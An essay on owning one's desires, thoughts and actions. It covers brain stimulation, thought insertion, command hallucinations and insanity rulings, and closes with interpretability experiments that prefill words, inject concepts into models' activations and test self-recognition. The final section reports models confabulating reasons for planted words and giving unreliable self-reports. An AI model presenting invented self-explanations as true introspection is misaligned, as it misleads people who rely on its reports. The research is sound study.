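Matheson objects to Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu's account on the grounds that people can be responsible for acting on desires that conflict. A man who is torn about charity may give money one week and refuse the next, and it seems we can credit both choices to him. If owning a desire requires consistency, at least one of these desires isn't his. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu would ask him to decide which desire matters more, but many people never decide.

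A patient might also have two sets of values, each internally consistent, and no further values to help choose between them. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu admit that they have no easy answer. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest treating the set that other people widely share as the authentic one, which would suit the patient's family. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017) advises families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, because having values imposed by others can be alienating.

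### Does it matter how the desire got there?

Many philosophers think the origin of Larry's desire to rob the bank keeps it from being his own. Some require an agent's desires to have the right kind of history, while others require only that they lack the wrong kind, such as having been produced by a hypnotist.

Matheson agrees that Larry isn't responsible but thinks we can explain this without mentioning the past. For him, a person owns a desire if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of psychological states. The test of coherence is whether an ideal narrator, who knew everything in the person's mind, could explain the action by an intelligible story, even if the states aren't strictly consistent. When Matheson gives money to a homeless man, the story might be that he often feels guilty when he walks past, that he had change in his pocket, and that he likes dogs and the man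 had one. No such story connects Larry's memories, affections and plans to a bank robbery.

This works because the hypnotist added only a few desires to a mind that otherwise remained Larry's. If the hypnotist had replaced everything, and given Larry the memories, friends and ambitions of a contented bank robber, the robbery would make sense. Matheson's account then seems to imply that it was Larry's own, which is hard to accept if the hypnotist made these changes only the night before. But those who appeal to history have to explain how this differs from a terrible childhood, which can also give someone a complete and consistent set of bad values that he never chose.

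In either version, Larry did rob the bank. Richter makes the same point about a good person who has been brainwashed into wrongdoing. Such a person still acts intentionally and can adapt her plans, and if she isn't the one acting, it is hard to say who is. The disagreement is about whether the action is hers in the stronger sense that makes her responsible for it.

A ban on manipulation doesn't help much with brain stimulation, because patients normally agree to it and nobody is trying to trick them. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) discusses a different worry, taken from Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer. They worry that stimulation can change a patient at once while she remains passive, whereas talking therapy requires her to take part, so she can consider each new way of thinking and accept or reject it.

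Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu broadly agree, but they also think stimulation could give some patients more control over their lives. If a woman with anorexia wants to eat and can't overcome the compulsion to starve herself, stimulation might help her do what she already wants. If it instead gave her an appetite she didn't want, she would have one more desire to struggle against. She is equally passive in both cases, and the change has the same kind of history, so that history can't explain why one meal is more her own than the other.

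### Being glad that something happened

People who say they wouldn't change a decision often mean only that they are glad about how things turned out. In an example from Salow's *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, a couple can adopt one of two boys. Bob will have a miserable life if they don't adopt him, while Alfred will manage reasonably well without them. They choose Alfred for his cute smile, which is a poor reason. Years later they love Alfred and are extremely glad they chose him.

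R. Jay Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that attachments like theirs can make it inappropriate to regret a decision all things considered, even if it was wrong. He thinks that loving someone involves something like a willingness to bring about whatever was necessary for that person to be in our lives. Critics object that this treats looking back like choosing between possible pasts, but affirming or regretting something partly means accepting that it is no longer up to us.

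Wallace also holds that the couple can still deserve blame. Salow disagrees, but only if they would approve of the decision when applying their present values to the information they had at the time. A man who bets his family's savings at roulette and wins may be delighted, but he can't approve of the bet without relying on his knowledge of where the ball landed, so he should still feel remorse. The couple can approve without relying on such knowledge, because they now have a special reason to care about Alfred's welfare. Salow concludes that although they acted wrongly, they shouldn't feel remorse and, more tentatively, that nobody should blame them.

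Whoever is right about blame, the adoption was the couple's own doing from the day they signed the papers. Their love for Alfred changes how they should feel about the adoption, and perhaps how we should treat them, but it doesn't change who adopted him.

A person can also be glad of something she didn't do. Suppose one of Penfield's patients had been afraid that her hand was paralysed, and was delighted to see it move. Even if she approved of the movement from then on, Penfield would still have been the one who moved her hand. So the later-endorsement view can't be right about everything a body does. At most, it could apply to things the person did, at least in the ordinary sense in which Nadia sent her email.

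The manic man's spending would qualify, since buying things on credit takes some planning. Suppose he bought a car and, once his judgement returned, decided to keep it and go on paying for it. That decision would be his own, much as a company can ratify a contract that someone made in its name without permission. But it would be a new decision about the car, and we would still have to ask how far the mania caused the purchase.

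He chose the ward with the stimulator off, when he could remember what the current did to him and compare it with lying in bed, so whether the choice was his own doesn't depend on anything he said later. If he had told the nurses a month later, in high spirits, that it was the best decision of his life, they would have had little reason to take this as confirmation.

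## Thoughts and voices that seem to come from someone else

Wilder Penfield's patients were right that somebody else had moved their hands, because he had stimulated their brains with an electrode. Some people with schizophrenia say that somebody else is thinking in their minds, although nobody is stimulating their brains. In 1970, the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a 29-year-old woman who would look out of her window and think that the garden looked nice. She said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, would then come into her mind: "He treats my mind like a screen and flashes his thoughts on to it."

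Psychiatrists call this thought insertion. The woman meant that the thoughts in her mind were Andrews's own, not just that he had influenced her, as he might have influenced anyone who watched his programmes. Sterzer, Mishara and colleagues (2016), in *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance*, estimate that about half of all people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia experience thought insertion.

### Inserted thoughts, voices and obsessions

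According to *A review of functional and structural neuroimaging studies*, 60 to 90 per cent of people with schizophrenia hear voices when nobody is speaking. Doctors call these auditory verbal hallucinations. A voice may insult someone, encourage her, give her orders or comment on what she is doing. She may recognise it as her late father's or have no idea whose it is. Some people with other diagnoses also hear voices, as do some people with none (Wilkinson and Alderson-Day, 2015, *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*).

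People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, by contrast, don't doubt that their unwanted thoughts are their own. Many times a day, a father with this disorder might imagine throwing his baby down the stairs. He desperately wants the thought to stop, and it frightens him partly because he knows it is his. Milder thoughts of this kind are very common. When Adam Radomsky and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 students in 13 countries, 94 per cent reported at least one unwanted, intrusive thought in the previous three months.

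Inserted thoughts are harder to separate from voices. Early in the twentieth century, the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had patients who described "soundless voices" and "audible thoughts". Ratcliffe and Wilkinson (2015), in *Thought Insertion Clarified*, argue that thought insertion and some verbal hallucinations are the same experience described in two ways. Humpston, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *From Computation to the First-Person*, also doubt that we can always tell them apart. But many patients report both, presumably because they notice some difference.

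### His thought in her mind

*Explaining inserted thoughts* points out that it seems impossible to be directly aware of someone else's thought. Mellor's patient could not look into Andrews's mind, so if she was directly aware of a thought, it must have been hers.

The standard account, as Wilkinson and Alderson-Day call it, is meant to explain such reports by separating two ways a thought can be mine. It can occur in my mind, and I can produce it. On this account, the patient keeps her sense of ownership, the feeling that the thought is in her mind, but loses her sense of agency, the feeling that she is producing it.

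But most ordinary thoughts also arrive without our producing them. A woman who is ironing remembers that it is her sister's birthday, and an hour later she has an advertising jingle in her head. She didn't set out to think either thought. Harry Frankfurt remarked that such thoughts seem less like thoughts we think than like thoughts we find occurring within us. Yet the woman would not think that hers belonged to someone else.

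*Dream Insertion* describes a man with schizophrenia who believed that an outside agent was putting dreams into his mind. Hardly anyone feels that they are making up their dreams, so the lack of that feeling can't be what persuaded him that his came from someone else.

Some philosophers think that people with inserted thoughts lose more than the sense of agency. In *A role for ownership and authorship in the analysis of thought insertion*, Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome argue that people typically lack ownership of these thoughts as well. *Thought insertion as a disownership symptom* (2015) similarly argues that someone can remain the subject of a thought while losing the sense that it is her own. This view seems closer to what Mellor's patient said. If a neighbour's letter comes through my door, I can say that it is in my hall without admitting that it is mine in any sense. Others think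 the experience includes an added feeling that the thought is foreign.

These are better descriptions of thought insertion, but they don't explain why it happens. A good explanation has to fit both the father's obsession, which is horrible but feels like his own, and the experience of a patient whom Sterzer and a colleague interviewed. When this man had the thought of going to buy bananas, he believed that someone else, in the supermarket, was thinking it. The constant interruptions bothered him more than what the thought was about, which he didn't mind.

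### Failed prediction

In the comparator model, the brain predicts the results of its own commands to the muscles. Irwin Feinberg in 1978, and later Christopher Frith and John Campbell, extended this model to thinking. If thinking is a kind of action, the brain might also keep a copy of its command to think something and use it to recognise the thought when it comes. If the copy is missing or faulty, the thought will come as a surprise and seem to be someone else's. If this is right, people with inserted thoughts should also have trouble predicting the effects of their own movements, and there is some evidence that they do. Most people can't tickle themselves, because their brains predict the touch and dampen the sensation, but some people with schizophrenia apparently can.

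But it isn't clear what the brain would predict in the case of a thought. When a woman reaches for a cup, she intends to move her arm, and the movement changes what she feels and sees. She doesn't normally intend to have a thought before she has it. If she did, she would need a further intention to form that intention, and so on without end. A thought also doesn't usually have sensory effects that her brain could compare with a prediction. According to Sterzer and colleagues, Frith himself has given up this explanation of thought insertion.

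The model also can't explain why the woman at the ironing board accepts the thought of her sister's birthday as her own, since she didn't predict it either. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* suggests a repair in which brief surprise is normal and harmless, and a thought feels inserted only if the brain can't get rid of the error. The woman's surprise passes once she remembers the date and the thought makes sense to her. This might also explain the bananas, which the patient could not connect with anything he had been thinking about. But many people have had a tune in their head all day without finding out why, and they don't believe someone else put it there.

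### A thought that doesn't fit

George Graham and G. Lynn Stephens explain thought insertion through people's ideas of themselves. On their view, we believe that we are the ones thinking a thought when it fits with what we believe we want, value and think. When a thought seems completely out of character, a person may conclude that someone else is thinking it. If so, inserted thoughts should be strange or shocking, and in some patients they are.

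The theory gives the wrong result for both our cases. Buying bananas is not out of character for anyone, while the father finds the thought of hurting his baby more foreign than almost any other. Gallagher and Trigg object in *Agency and Anxiety* (2016) that someone who notices such an inconsistency could more simply conclude that she had made a mistake or was being inconsistent.

Daniel Wegner held a related view that we feel we produce our thoughts when they are consistent with what we were thinking before. He took voices as evidence that this feeling is an illusion. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* reports the objection that, although incoherent thinking is common in schizophrenia, it isn't the usual explanation of voices, and people can lose the sense of agency without thinking incoherently. As with movements, the feeling may be generally reliable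 even if it sometimes fails.

### A thought that the person can't stand behind

Bortolotti and Broome use "authorship" to mean more than producing a thought. A man is the author of his belief that his neighbour is dishonest if he can give reasons for it, such as that the neighbour never returned his ladder. Endorsement is then a mark of one's own thoughts, much as Frankfurt made it a mark of one's own desires. But their account appeals to reasons, so it needn't start a regress of higher-order attitudes. Someone with an inserted thought doesn't ascribe it to herself and can't defend it with reasons.

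The account predicts that people won't be committed to their inserted thoughts, which is often true. Mellor's patient didn't offer to defend Andrews's opinions. But the man with the bananas could easily have had a reason to buy some, and the father has no reason to hurt his baby. Bortolotti and Broome can answer that the father still ascribes his thought to himself, so he lacks authorship but not ownership. This separates the two cases correctly, but it also means that being unable to endorse a thought isn't what makes it seem to belong to someone else. We still need to know why the man with the bananas stopped ascribing his thought to himself.

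In *Authorship and control over thoughts* (2015), Gottfried Vosgerau and Martin Voss discuss ordinary thoughts that we have but don't claim to have authored. When a friend tells me that the train is late, I think so too, but the thought came from her. They argue that people work out who authored a thought from several things at once, including the context and the other people involved. They therefore reject what philosophers of psychiatry call "endorsement models", on which the patient simply believes that things are as she experiences them. If Vosgerau and Voss are right, thoughts don't come with a basic feeling of authorship that an illness could remove.

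### Misplaced salience

Sterzer and colleagues suggest that the brain gives inserted thoughts too much importance. In their account, the brain constantly predicts what will come next and pays attention to what it failed to predict. The less precise the prediction, the more weight the brain gives to a surprise. Similarly, people rely more on a tone to judge when they pressed a button if their sense of the movement is poor.

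Our previous thoughts normally help to predict the next one. Sterzer and colleagues propose that these predictions become imprecise in schizophrenia. An ordinary thought can then seem to come from nowhere and feel as striking as a sudden noise. The person looks for an explanation and decides that someone else put the thought there. In the 1920s, psychiatrists in Heidelberg took mescaline to find out what psychosis was like. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, reported that thoughts seemed to become sensory.

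This is the best explanation of the bananas, because it allows a thought to feel foreign even if its content is dull. It also predicts that inserted thoughts will feel like interruptions, which is what the patient complained about. But the father's obsession is very striking too, and he doesn't think anyone inserted it. The theory also doesn't explain why a patient would blame another person rather than, say, a lack of sleep. Mellor's patient may have attributed her thoughts to Andrews because she often saw him on television, which is the kind of influence Vosgerau and Voss have in mind.

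The theory is also difficult to test. Humpston and colleagues report that people with schizophrenia rely too little on their expectations in some experiments and too much in others. In a 2017 study, Albert Powers and colleagues repeatedly showed people an image together with a faint tone. When the image later appeared without the tone, people who heard voices were much more likely than others to report hearing it. Supporters can accommodate both patterns by supposing that different levels of the brain go wrong in different ways, but they need to specify in advance which pattern the theory predicts.

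### What the brain does with silent speech

The failed-prediction theory may work better for voices than for inserted thoughts, because inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads, is more like an action. Researchers have detected slight activity in the speech muscles when people talk to themselves silently. Around 1950, Louis Gould placed a microphone on the throats of patients who heard voices and picked up faint whispering while they heard the voices. Perhaps the patients were producing the words themselves without recognising them as their own.

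When someone speaks aloud, her auditory cortex responds less to her own voice than it would to a recording of it. Scientists measure this with the N1, a change in the brain's electrical activity about a tenth of a second after a sound. *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* (Whitford, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens with inner speech. The study compared 55 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder who currently heard voices, 44 patients who didn't, and 43 healthy people.

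Participants watched a line move across a screen. When it reached a mark, they heard a recorded "ba" or "bi". In some blocks they also had to say one of these syllables silently at the same moment, so that it either matched the recording or didn't. In other blocks they only listened.

In healthy people, the N1 was smaller when the silent syllable matched the recording than when they only listened (by 0.38 standard deviations). In people who heard voices, it was larger (by 0.41). In patients who didn't currently hear voices, the N1 was about the same in both conditions. Across all patients, those with more severe voices tended to show less reduction in the N1 or a larger N1, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

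The reversal surprised the researchers, who had expected the voice-hearers to show no damping. They suggest that inner speech makes matching sounds more noticeable to these people, who then confuse the inner speech with speech from outside. The results for mismatched syllables make it less likely that the patients were just paying less attention.

Still, the study doesn't show that this is how voices arise. The participants produced their silent syllables on purpose and, as far as we know, nobody thought the syllables came from someone else. On average, the voice-hearers rated their success at imagining the right syllable at about 4.5 out of 5. An enlarged N1 is therefore not enough to make inner speech seem foreign. The voice-hearers were also taking higher doses of medication, although dose was not significantly related to the effect. Of the 44 patients without current voices, 28 had heard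 them in the past, but their brain responses were no different from those of the patients with no record of voices. This makes it harder to treat the N1 as a sign of a lasting tendency to hear voices.

Evidence from speaking aloud is mixed. *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations* (Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 people who heard voices with 15 healthy people as they said "ah" and later listened to recordings of themselves. Speaking damped the brain's response less in the voice-hearers, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.095). Patients whose voices were more severe showed less damping (correlation 0.54). With only 14 patients, a few people could have produced this correlation, and several earlier studies found no such relationship.

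If voices are unrecognised inner speech, we might also expect people with a strong inner voice to have more hallucinations. The University of Auckland's *Uncovering the secrets of the ‘silent mind’* (2026) describes a survey of 344 people that didn't find this, although people who could vividly imagine sounds did report more hallucinatory experiences. This fits an objection that Wilkinson and Alderson-Day discuss, that inner speech often has no pitch, tone or volume, so failing to recognise it should produce a foreign thought rather than a foreign voice. Since voices vary so much, unrecognised inner speech may explain some of them, while others may be closer to intrusive memories.

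### Obeying a voice

So far the person has only had a thought or heard a voice. When a voice tells a man to break a window and he breaks it, he has done something, and we can ask who decided that he would.

Many people who hear voices giving commands don't obey them. In 1990, John Junginger asked 51 psychiatric patients about their most recent command from a voice, and 39 per cent said they had obeyed it. In his 1995 study of 93 inpatients, 56 per cent had obeyed at least in part. In both studies, people were more likely to obey a voice they could identify. Dale McNiel and colleagues (2000) asked 103 inpatients about the previous year. Thirty per cent had heard voices telling them to hurt others, and 22 per cent said they had obeyed such a command. These figures rely on what patients were willing to admit, and people who ignore their voices are less likely to end up in hospital.

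People's beliefs about a voice also seem to affect how they respond to it. Paul Chadwick and Max Birchwood (1994) interviewed 26 people who heard voices and found that they generally resisted voices they thought malicious and cooperated with those they thought kind. Other people carry out part of a command, or do something less harmful, hoping to quiet the voice. A woman whose voice tells her to burn down the house might burn a tea towel in the sink instead.

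The woman seems to be responding to reasons, even if they are bad ones. She considers who is speaking, what will happen if she refuses and how little she can get away with. She then decides to burn the towel, and we can explain her decision by what she believes and fears. The voice doesn't move her hand the way Penfield's electrode moved his patients' hands, and she isn't trying to stop her hand from lighting the match, as someone with an anarchic hand might.

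A patient quoted by Gallagher and Trigg said that a computer in his brain made him turn left or right. If he is right that his own intentions had no part in the turning, it may not have been something he did. Someone who obeys a voice, by contrast, usually hears a command before acting on it, which leaves room for her to decide whether to obey.

In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), the psychologist Julian Jaynes claimed that until about three thousand years ago, people had no inner life in which to make decisions. When habit wasn't enough to guide them, he thought, one half of the brain sent signals to the other, which they heard as a god telling them what to do. He relied heavily on the *Iliad*, where gods often tell the heroes how to act. The philosopher Ned Block objected that this evidence concerns how people described their minds, not how their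 minds worked. Even in the *Iliad*, Athena asks Achilles whether he will obey her, and he gives a reason for obeying.

### When God gives the order

American courts have had to decide whether someone who kills believing that God commanded it is responsible. In many states, a defendant is legally insane if a mental disease prevented her from knowing what she was doing or that it was wrong. A woman who believes that God has ordered her to kill her child may know that she is killing him and that the police will arrest her for it, but still be certain that it is right.

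Hans Schmidt, a priest in New York, killed a woman in 1913 and said God had told him to sacrifice her. He later admitted that he had made this up, and the state's highest court upheld his conviction in *People v. Schmidt* (1915). Judge Benjamin Cardozo nevertheless imagined a mother who sincerely believed God had commanded her to kill her child, and thought it would be "a mockery" to say she knew her act was wrong. Lawyers call such a command a deific decree.

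In *State v. Crenshaw* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington gave a different reason for excusing such a mother, which was that "her free will has been subsumed by her belief in the deity's decree". Rodney Crenshaw had killed his wife because he believed she had been unfaithful and that his religion required him to kill her. The court upheld his conviction because he was following what he took to be a religious duty, not a command he believed God had given him. In *State v. Cameron*, decided the same year, the court ordered a new trial for a man who had killed his stepmother and believed God had told him to.

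It is hard to see why a command should displace someone's will if a religious duty doesn't. A soldier who obeys an order he thinks is legitimate has decided to obey it, and his trust in his commander explains why. The mother's trust in God could explain her decision in the same way. She might plan the killing carefully, wait until her husband is out, and stop if she comes to believe that God has changed his mind, as Abraham stopped when the angel called to him. Her will would then be working normally, even though she was acting on a delusion.

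Two cases in Texas show how much can depend on whose command a person believes she is obeying. Andrea Yates drowned her five children in 2001, and Deanna Laney killed two of her sons in 2003. The psychiatrist Park Dietz examined both women. He told the court that Yates had known that killing her children was wrong, partly because she believed that the idea came from Satan. He concluded that Laney had not known it was wrong, because she believed that God had ordered it. One jury convicted Yates and another acquitted Laney, but after an appeal, a new jury found Yates insane too in 2006. Dietz's distinction concerns what each woman knew about right and wrong, and a woman who believes she is obeying God needn't have less control over herself than one who believes she is obeying Satan.

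The Colorado Supreme Court took a more sensible approach in *People v. Serravo* (1992), where a man had stabbed his wife because he believed God wanted him to end the marriage. It treated the supposed command as evidence about whether he could tell right from wrong, rather than as a separate exception. On this approach, we can say both that the mother decided to kill her child and that she shouldn't be punished for it. If she had been sleepwalking, as Kenneth Parks apparently was, the killing would have been legally involuntary.

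Some people who obey voices do have less control. A man who has heard the same order all night and hasn't slept for three days may give in to make it stop, much as an addict gives in to a craving. We could reasonably excuse him because he could hardly resist any longer, even if he knew it was wrong. But we would be excusing him for a decision he made under great pressure, without having to suppose that the voice made it for him.

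### Talking back

If people obey voices partly because of what they believe about them, changing those beliefs should help. Birchwood and colleagues (2014) tested this with 197 people who had recently obeyed harmful commands or done something to appease the voice. All of them had their usual treatment, and about half also had therapy that questioned how powerful the voice was. A therapist might ask a man whether the voice had carried out its threats the last time he disobeyed. Among the people the researchers could follow up after 18 months, 28 per cent of those who had the therapy had fully obeyed a harmful command, compared with 46 per cent of the others.

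In AVATAR therapy, people who hear voices practise answering them. The patient helps to design a computer avatar with a face and a voice that resemble those of the speaker she hears. The therapist sits in another room and speaks to her through the avatar, repeating some of the things the voice says. He also encourages her in his own voice. She tells the avatar to leave her alone or explains why it is wrong about her. Over several sessions, the therapist makes the avatar less hostile and has it give in to her.

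In the AVATAR2 trial, Philippa Garety and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 345 people with psychosis to usual treatment alone or with one of two forms of avatar therapy, a brief form or a longer one that also dealt with the person's life history. At 16 weeks, distress about the voices was lower than with usual treatment alone, by 0.38 standard deviations for the brief form and 0.58 for the longer form. At 28 weeks, neither difference was statistically significant. People who had the longer therapy heard their voices less often than those who had usual treatment alone at both points.

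The trial compared the therapy with usual treatment, so some of the early benefit may have come from time with an attentive therapist. An earlier trial by Tom Craig and colleagues (2018) controlled for this by comparing AVATAR therapy with supportive counselling. Among its 150 participants, those who had AVATAR therapy heard less severe voices after 12 weeks, but the groups no longer differed significantly after 24 weeks.

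Neither treatment depends on persuading someone that she produces the voice herself. AVATAR therapy even gives the voice a face and treats it as somebody she can argue with. This suggests that people can gain some control over how they respond to a voice without feeling that they produce it, although AVATAR2 mainly measured distress, so its evidence about control is limited. If the voice tells a woman to cut herself and she refuses, the refusal is hers, even if she thinks someone else was speaking.

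## A language model asked whether it meant its own words

Someone who hears a voice usually can't prove that its words weren't her own. With a language model, a computer program that produces text, an experimenter can know who wrote each word. She can insert a word into the model's answer, ask the model whether it meant to say that word, and compare the reply with what she did. She can also inspect and alter the model's internal computation leading up to the word.

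### How someone else's word gets into the answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue many kinds of text, such as a recipe or a quarrel, but it has no fixed role in them.

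In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to answer users as a helpful character, usually called the Assistant. They show it good answers, or reward answers that people prefer or that are correct. The model can still write as a pirate or a librarian if a user asks. Researchers call such characters personas, and the Assistant is the default one.

The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading the text and predicting the next token. It computes them in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. Researchers can record the activations and partly work out what they represent. They can also add a pattern that represents bread, for example, to the activations, so that the model processes a sentence about paintings as if it also involved bread.

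A prefill is text that somebody else writes into the model's answer. Suppose a user asks which word comes to mind on reading "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and an experimenter fills in "bread". When the model writes its next reply, "bread" appears in the conversation in the same form as any word the model produced, and the model has no separate record of having chosen its words. It can detect the prefill only from the earlier text and the activations computed from that text, which made other words likely and "bread" very unlikely.

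Saying that a model claims something or apologises only describes the text it produces. Whether the model means anything by that text is part of the dispute.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine models made by Anthropic, his employer, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1. He gave a model a sentence, filled in an unrelated word as its answer, and asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

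He then added a pattern representing the concept of the word to the model's activations while it was processing the sentence, before it reached the prefilled word. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind, much as José Delgado's patient explained a movement that a current had caused. The reason was so odd that the model then backed away from it. In another example, it made up a more plausible reason and stood by it.

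Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and had another model judge whether each reply claimed the word or disowned it. As a control, he also planted the concept of a random other word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more willing to claim the prefill. He then compared apologies under the matching concept with those under the random concept or no planting, whichever produced fewer. On this strict measure, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other models showed a smaller one. Planting the matching concept after the prefill, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect.

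The model's reply therefore depends on something present before the word. Lindsey calls this the model's prior "intention" and suggests that the model checks the word against it. This resembles the comparator model of movement, in which the brain compares what happens with what it predicted.

But Lindsey planted the concept throughout the sentence, so he may have changed what the model associated with the sentence rather than what it planned to say. If the model now associated the painting with bread, "bread" would be a reasonable answer whether or not the model had planned to give it. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure he hadn't overwritten it, but someone can read a sentence correctly and still have strange associations with it. Lindsey allows for possibilities between working out the answer afresh and consulting a stored prediction.

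All the words in these comparisons were also prefills. To find out how well a model can tell its own words from other people's, we would have to ask it about words it had generated itself as well, and count how often it disowned those.

Another of Lindsey's tests shows how unreliable such reports can be. He told the models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never reported one in the 100 trials when he planted nothing. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the planted concept. In one failed trial, he planted "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

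The two tests also worked best at different depths, slightly more than halfway through the model's layers for changing its verdict on a prefill and about two thirds of the way through for detecting planted thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the model may use several narrow mechanisms. If so, success in one test gives us little reason to trust a model's other reports about itself.

### Surer of its own text

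A model might also react to its own text when nobody asks about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for such reactions in models' uncertainty about the next token. It measured this uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. H is zero when the model is certain what comes next, and about 0.69 when it assigns equal probability to two tokens and rules out the rest.

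Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and then every model read every answer. Each model was more certain when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. The effect can't be due to one model writing especially predictable prose, because the others were less certain about that prose than about their own.

The effect grew with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in models with about 70 billion, where a model's own text lowered H by 0.1 to 0.4. It also depended on post-training. The base version of OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage, didn't show it. After the first stage of post-training, the effect appeared only when the text was in the Assistant's part of the conversation. After later stages, it also appeared for text elsewhere.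 The first two stages didn't use the model's own current output, so a model apparently doesn't need to be trained on its own answers to become more certain about them.

Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. The surprise of a token, S, is −ln p, so an unlikely token has a high value. When a model's own predictions generate the text, S equals H on average. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy after the token, H′, roughly followed this rule:

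(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + b

When a token is more surprising than expected, the model becomes less certain about the next one, and when it is less surprising than expected, the model becomes more certain. In the post-trained model's conversations, the model also became much more certain when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers shifted the model's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, its uncertainty rose.

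This makes "recognition" somewhat too strong a word for the effect. A model could become more certain because its own text is easy for it to predict, without representing the text as its own, just as a man may relax when he hears a familiar tune without realizing that he wrote it.

Models also react when a prefill departs from the topic they would have chosen. Asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a post-trained model tends to choose the same food repeatedly, while a base model's choices vary much more. G. and Lindsey began the answer with "Haggis is" and measured the model's certainty over the next few hundred tokens. The post-trained model was less certain than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what it might write about.

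### Changing the plan afterwards

G. and Lindsey also had one model, Llama-3.1-70B, say directly whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. The researchers had the model answer the general request for a food, with "Haggis is" as a prefill. They then replaced the stored results for that request with those from the request to describe haggis. This left the visible text unchanged but made the stored request fit the prefill.

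They did this for five topics on which the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the change, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. The researchers could also make the model wrongly report a prefill when it had chosen the topic itself, by swapping in the record of a different request. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though for some only when they chose the right moment to make the swap.

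The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict. So the model can't simply have detected the prefill while writing and reported it later. It seems to compare the answer with the stored request only when it has to say whether they match.

This is one reason to think that the verdict and the change in certainty have different mechanisms. The change in certainty builds up token by token as the model writes, whereas the verdict depends on a comparison at the end. To test this further, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into two parts. One lay along the activation patterns that represent surprise and entropy, and the other contained everything else. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the second had the full effect of the swap.

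The evidence is strong for this task, but the task is narrow, with one model and a single pair of requests for each topic. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion study, also complicates the division between quiet and outright recognition. G. showed the same Llama model short summaries and asked whether it had written them. On average, it gave a probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. When he pushed its activations along a pattern related to entropy, it claimed nearly all the summaries, or nearly none if he pushed the other way. Some outright claims of authorship therefore depend on how the model represents uncertainty, even if its answer about the haggis didn't.

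### Would a pirate claim the Assistant's words?

The same network can write in the voice of many characters, so it isn't obvious who we are asking when we ask whether it wrote something. G. had the Llama model summarise 30 news articles, one sentence each, under 22 personas. He then asked the model which summaries it had written, with the model answering as each persona and as the ordinary Assistant.

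Each persona was the most likely to claim its own summaries, with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with only 0.05. The judgments weren't always mutual. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30.

The Assistant is right to disown the pirate's summaries if the question is about the character, but wrong if it is about the network, which wrote both characters' summaries. Either way, it isn't remembering anything, since it sees each summary without the conversation that produced it. It also claimed as its own many summaries that the base model had written. It recognises something closer to a style, as a novelist may recognise her style in a parody she didn't write.

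Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence were very predictable to the model and it still disowned them. For the personas least like the Assistant, the best guide to whether they claimed a summary was how predictable it was compared with when the model played the Assistant. The pirate, for example, tended to claim a summary that was more predictable to the model as the pirate than as the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the point of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was among the three best. The Assistant itself seemed to have no such point of comparison.

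G. suggests that telling a model to be a pirate shifts it away from its state as the Assistant, so the Assistant is the one alternative that every persona can still be compared with. He hasn't tested this, and his evidence about personas is mostly correlations in one model. If he is right, the Assistant has a special place in the network, which is a reason to consider it when we ask whether a model has a self. But a state can be the reference point for other states without being a self.

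### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a more general account of which internal states a model can report, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than any in Lindsey's study. For each token, they looked for the activation pattern that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

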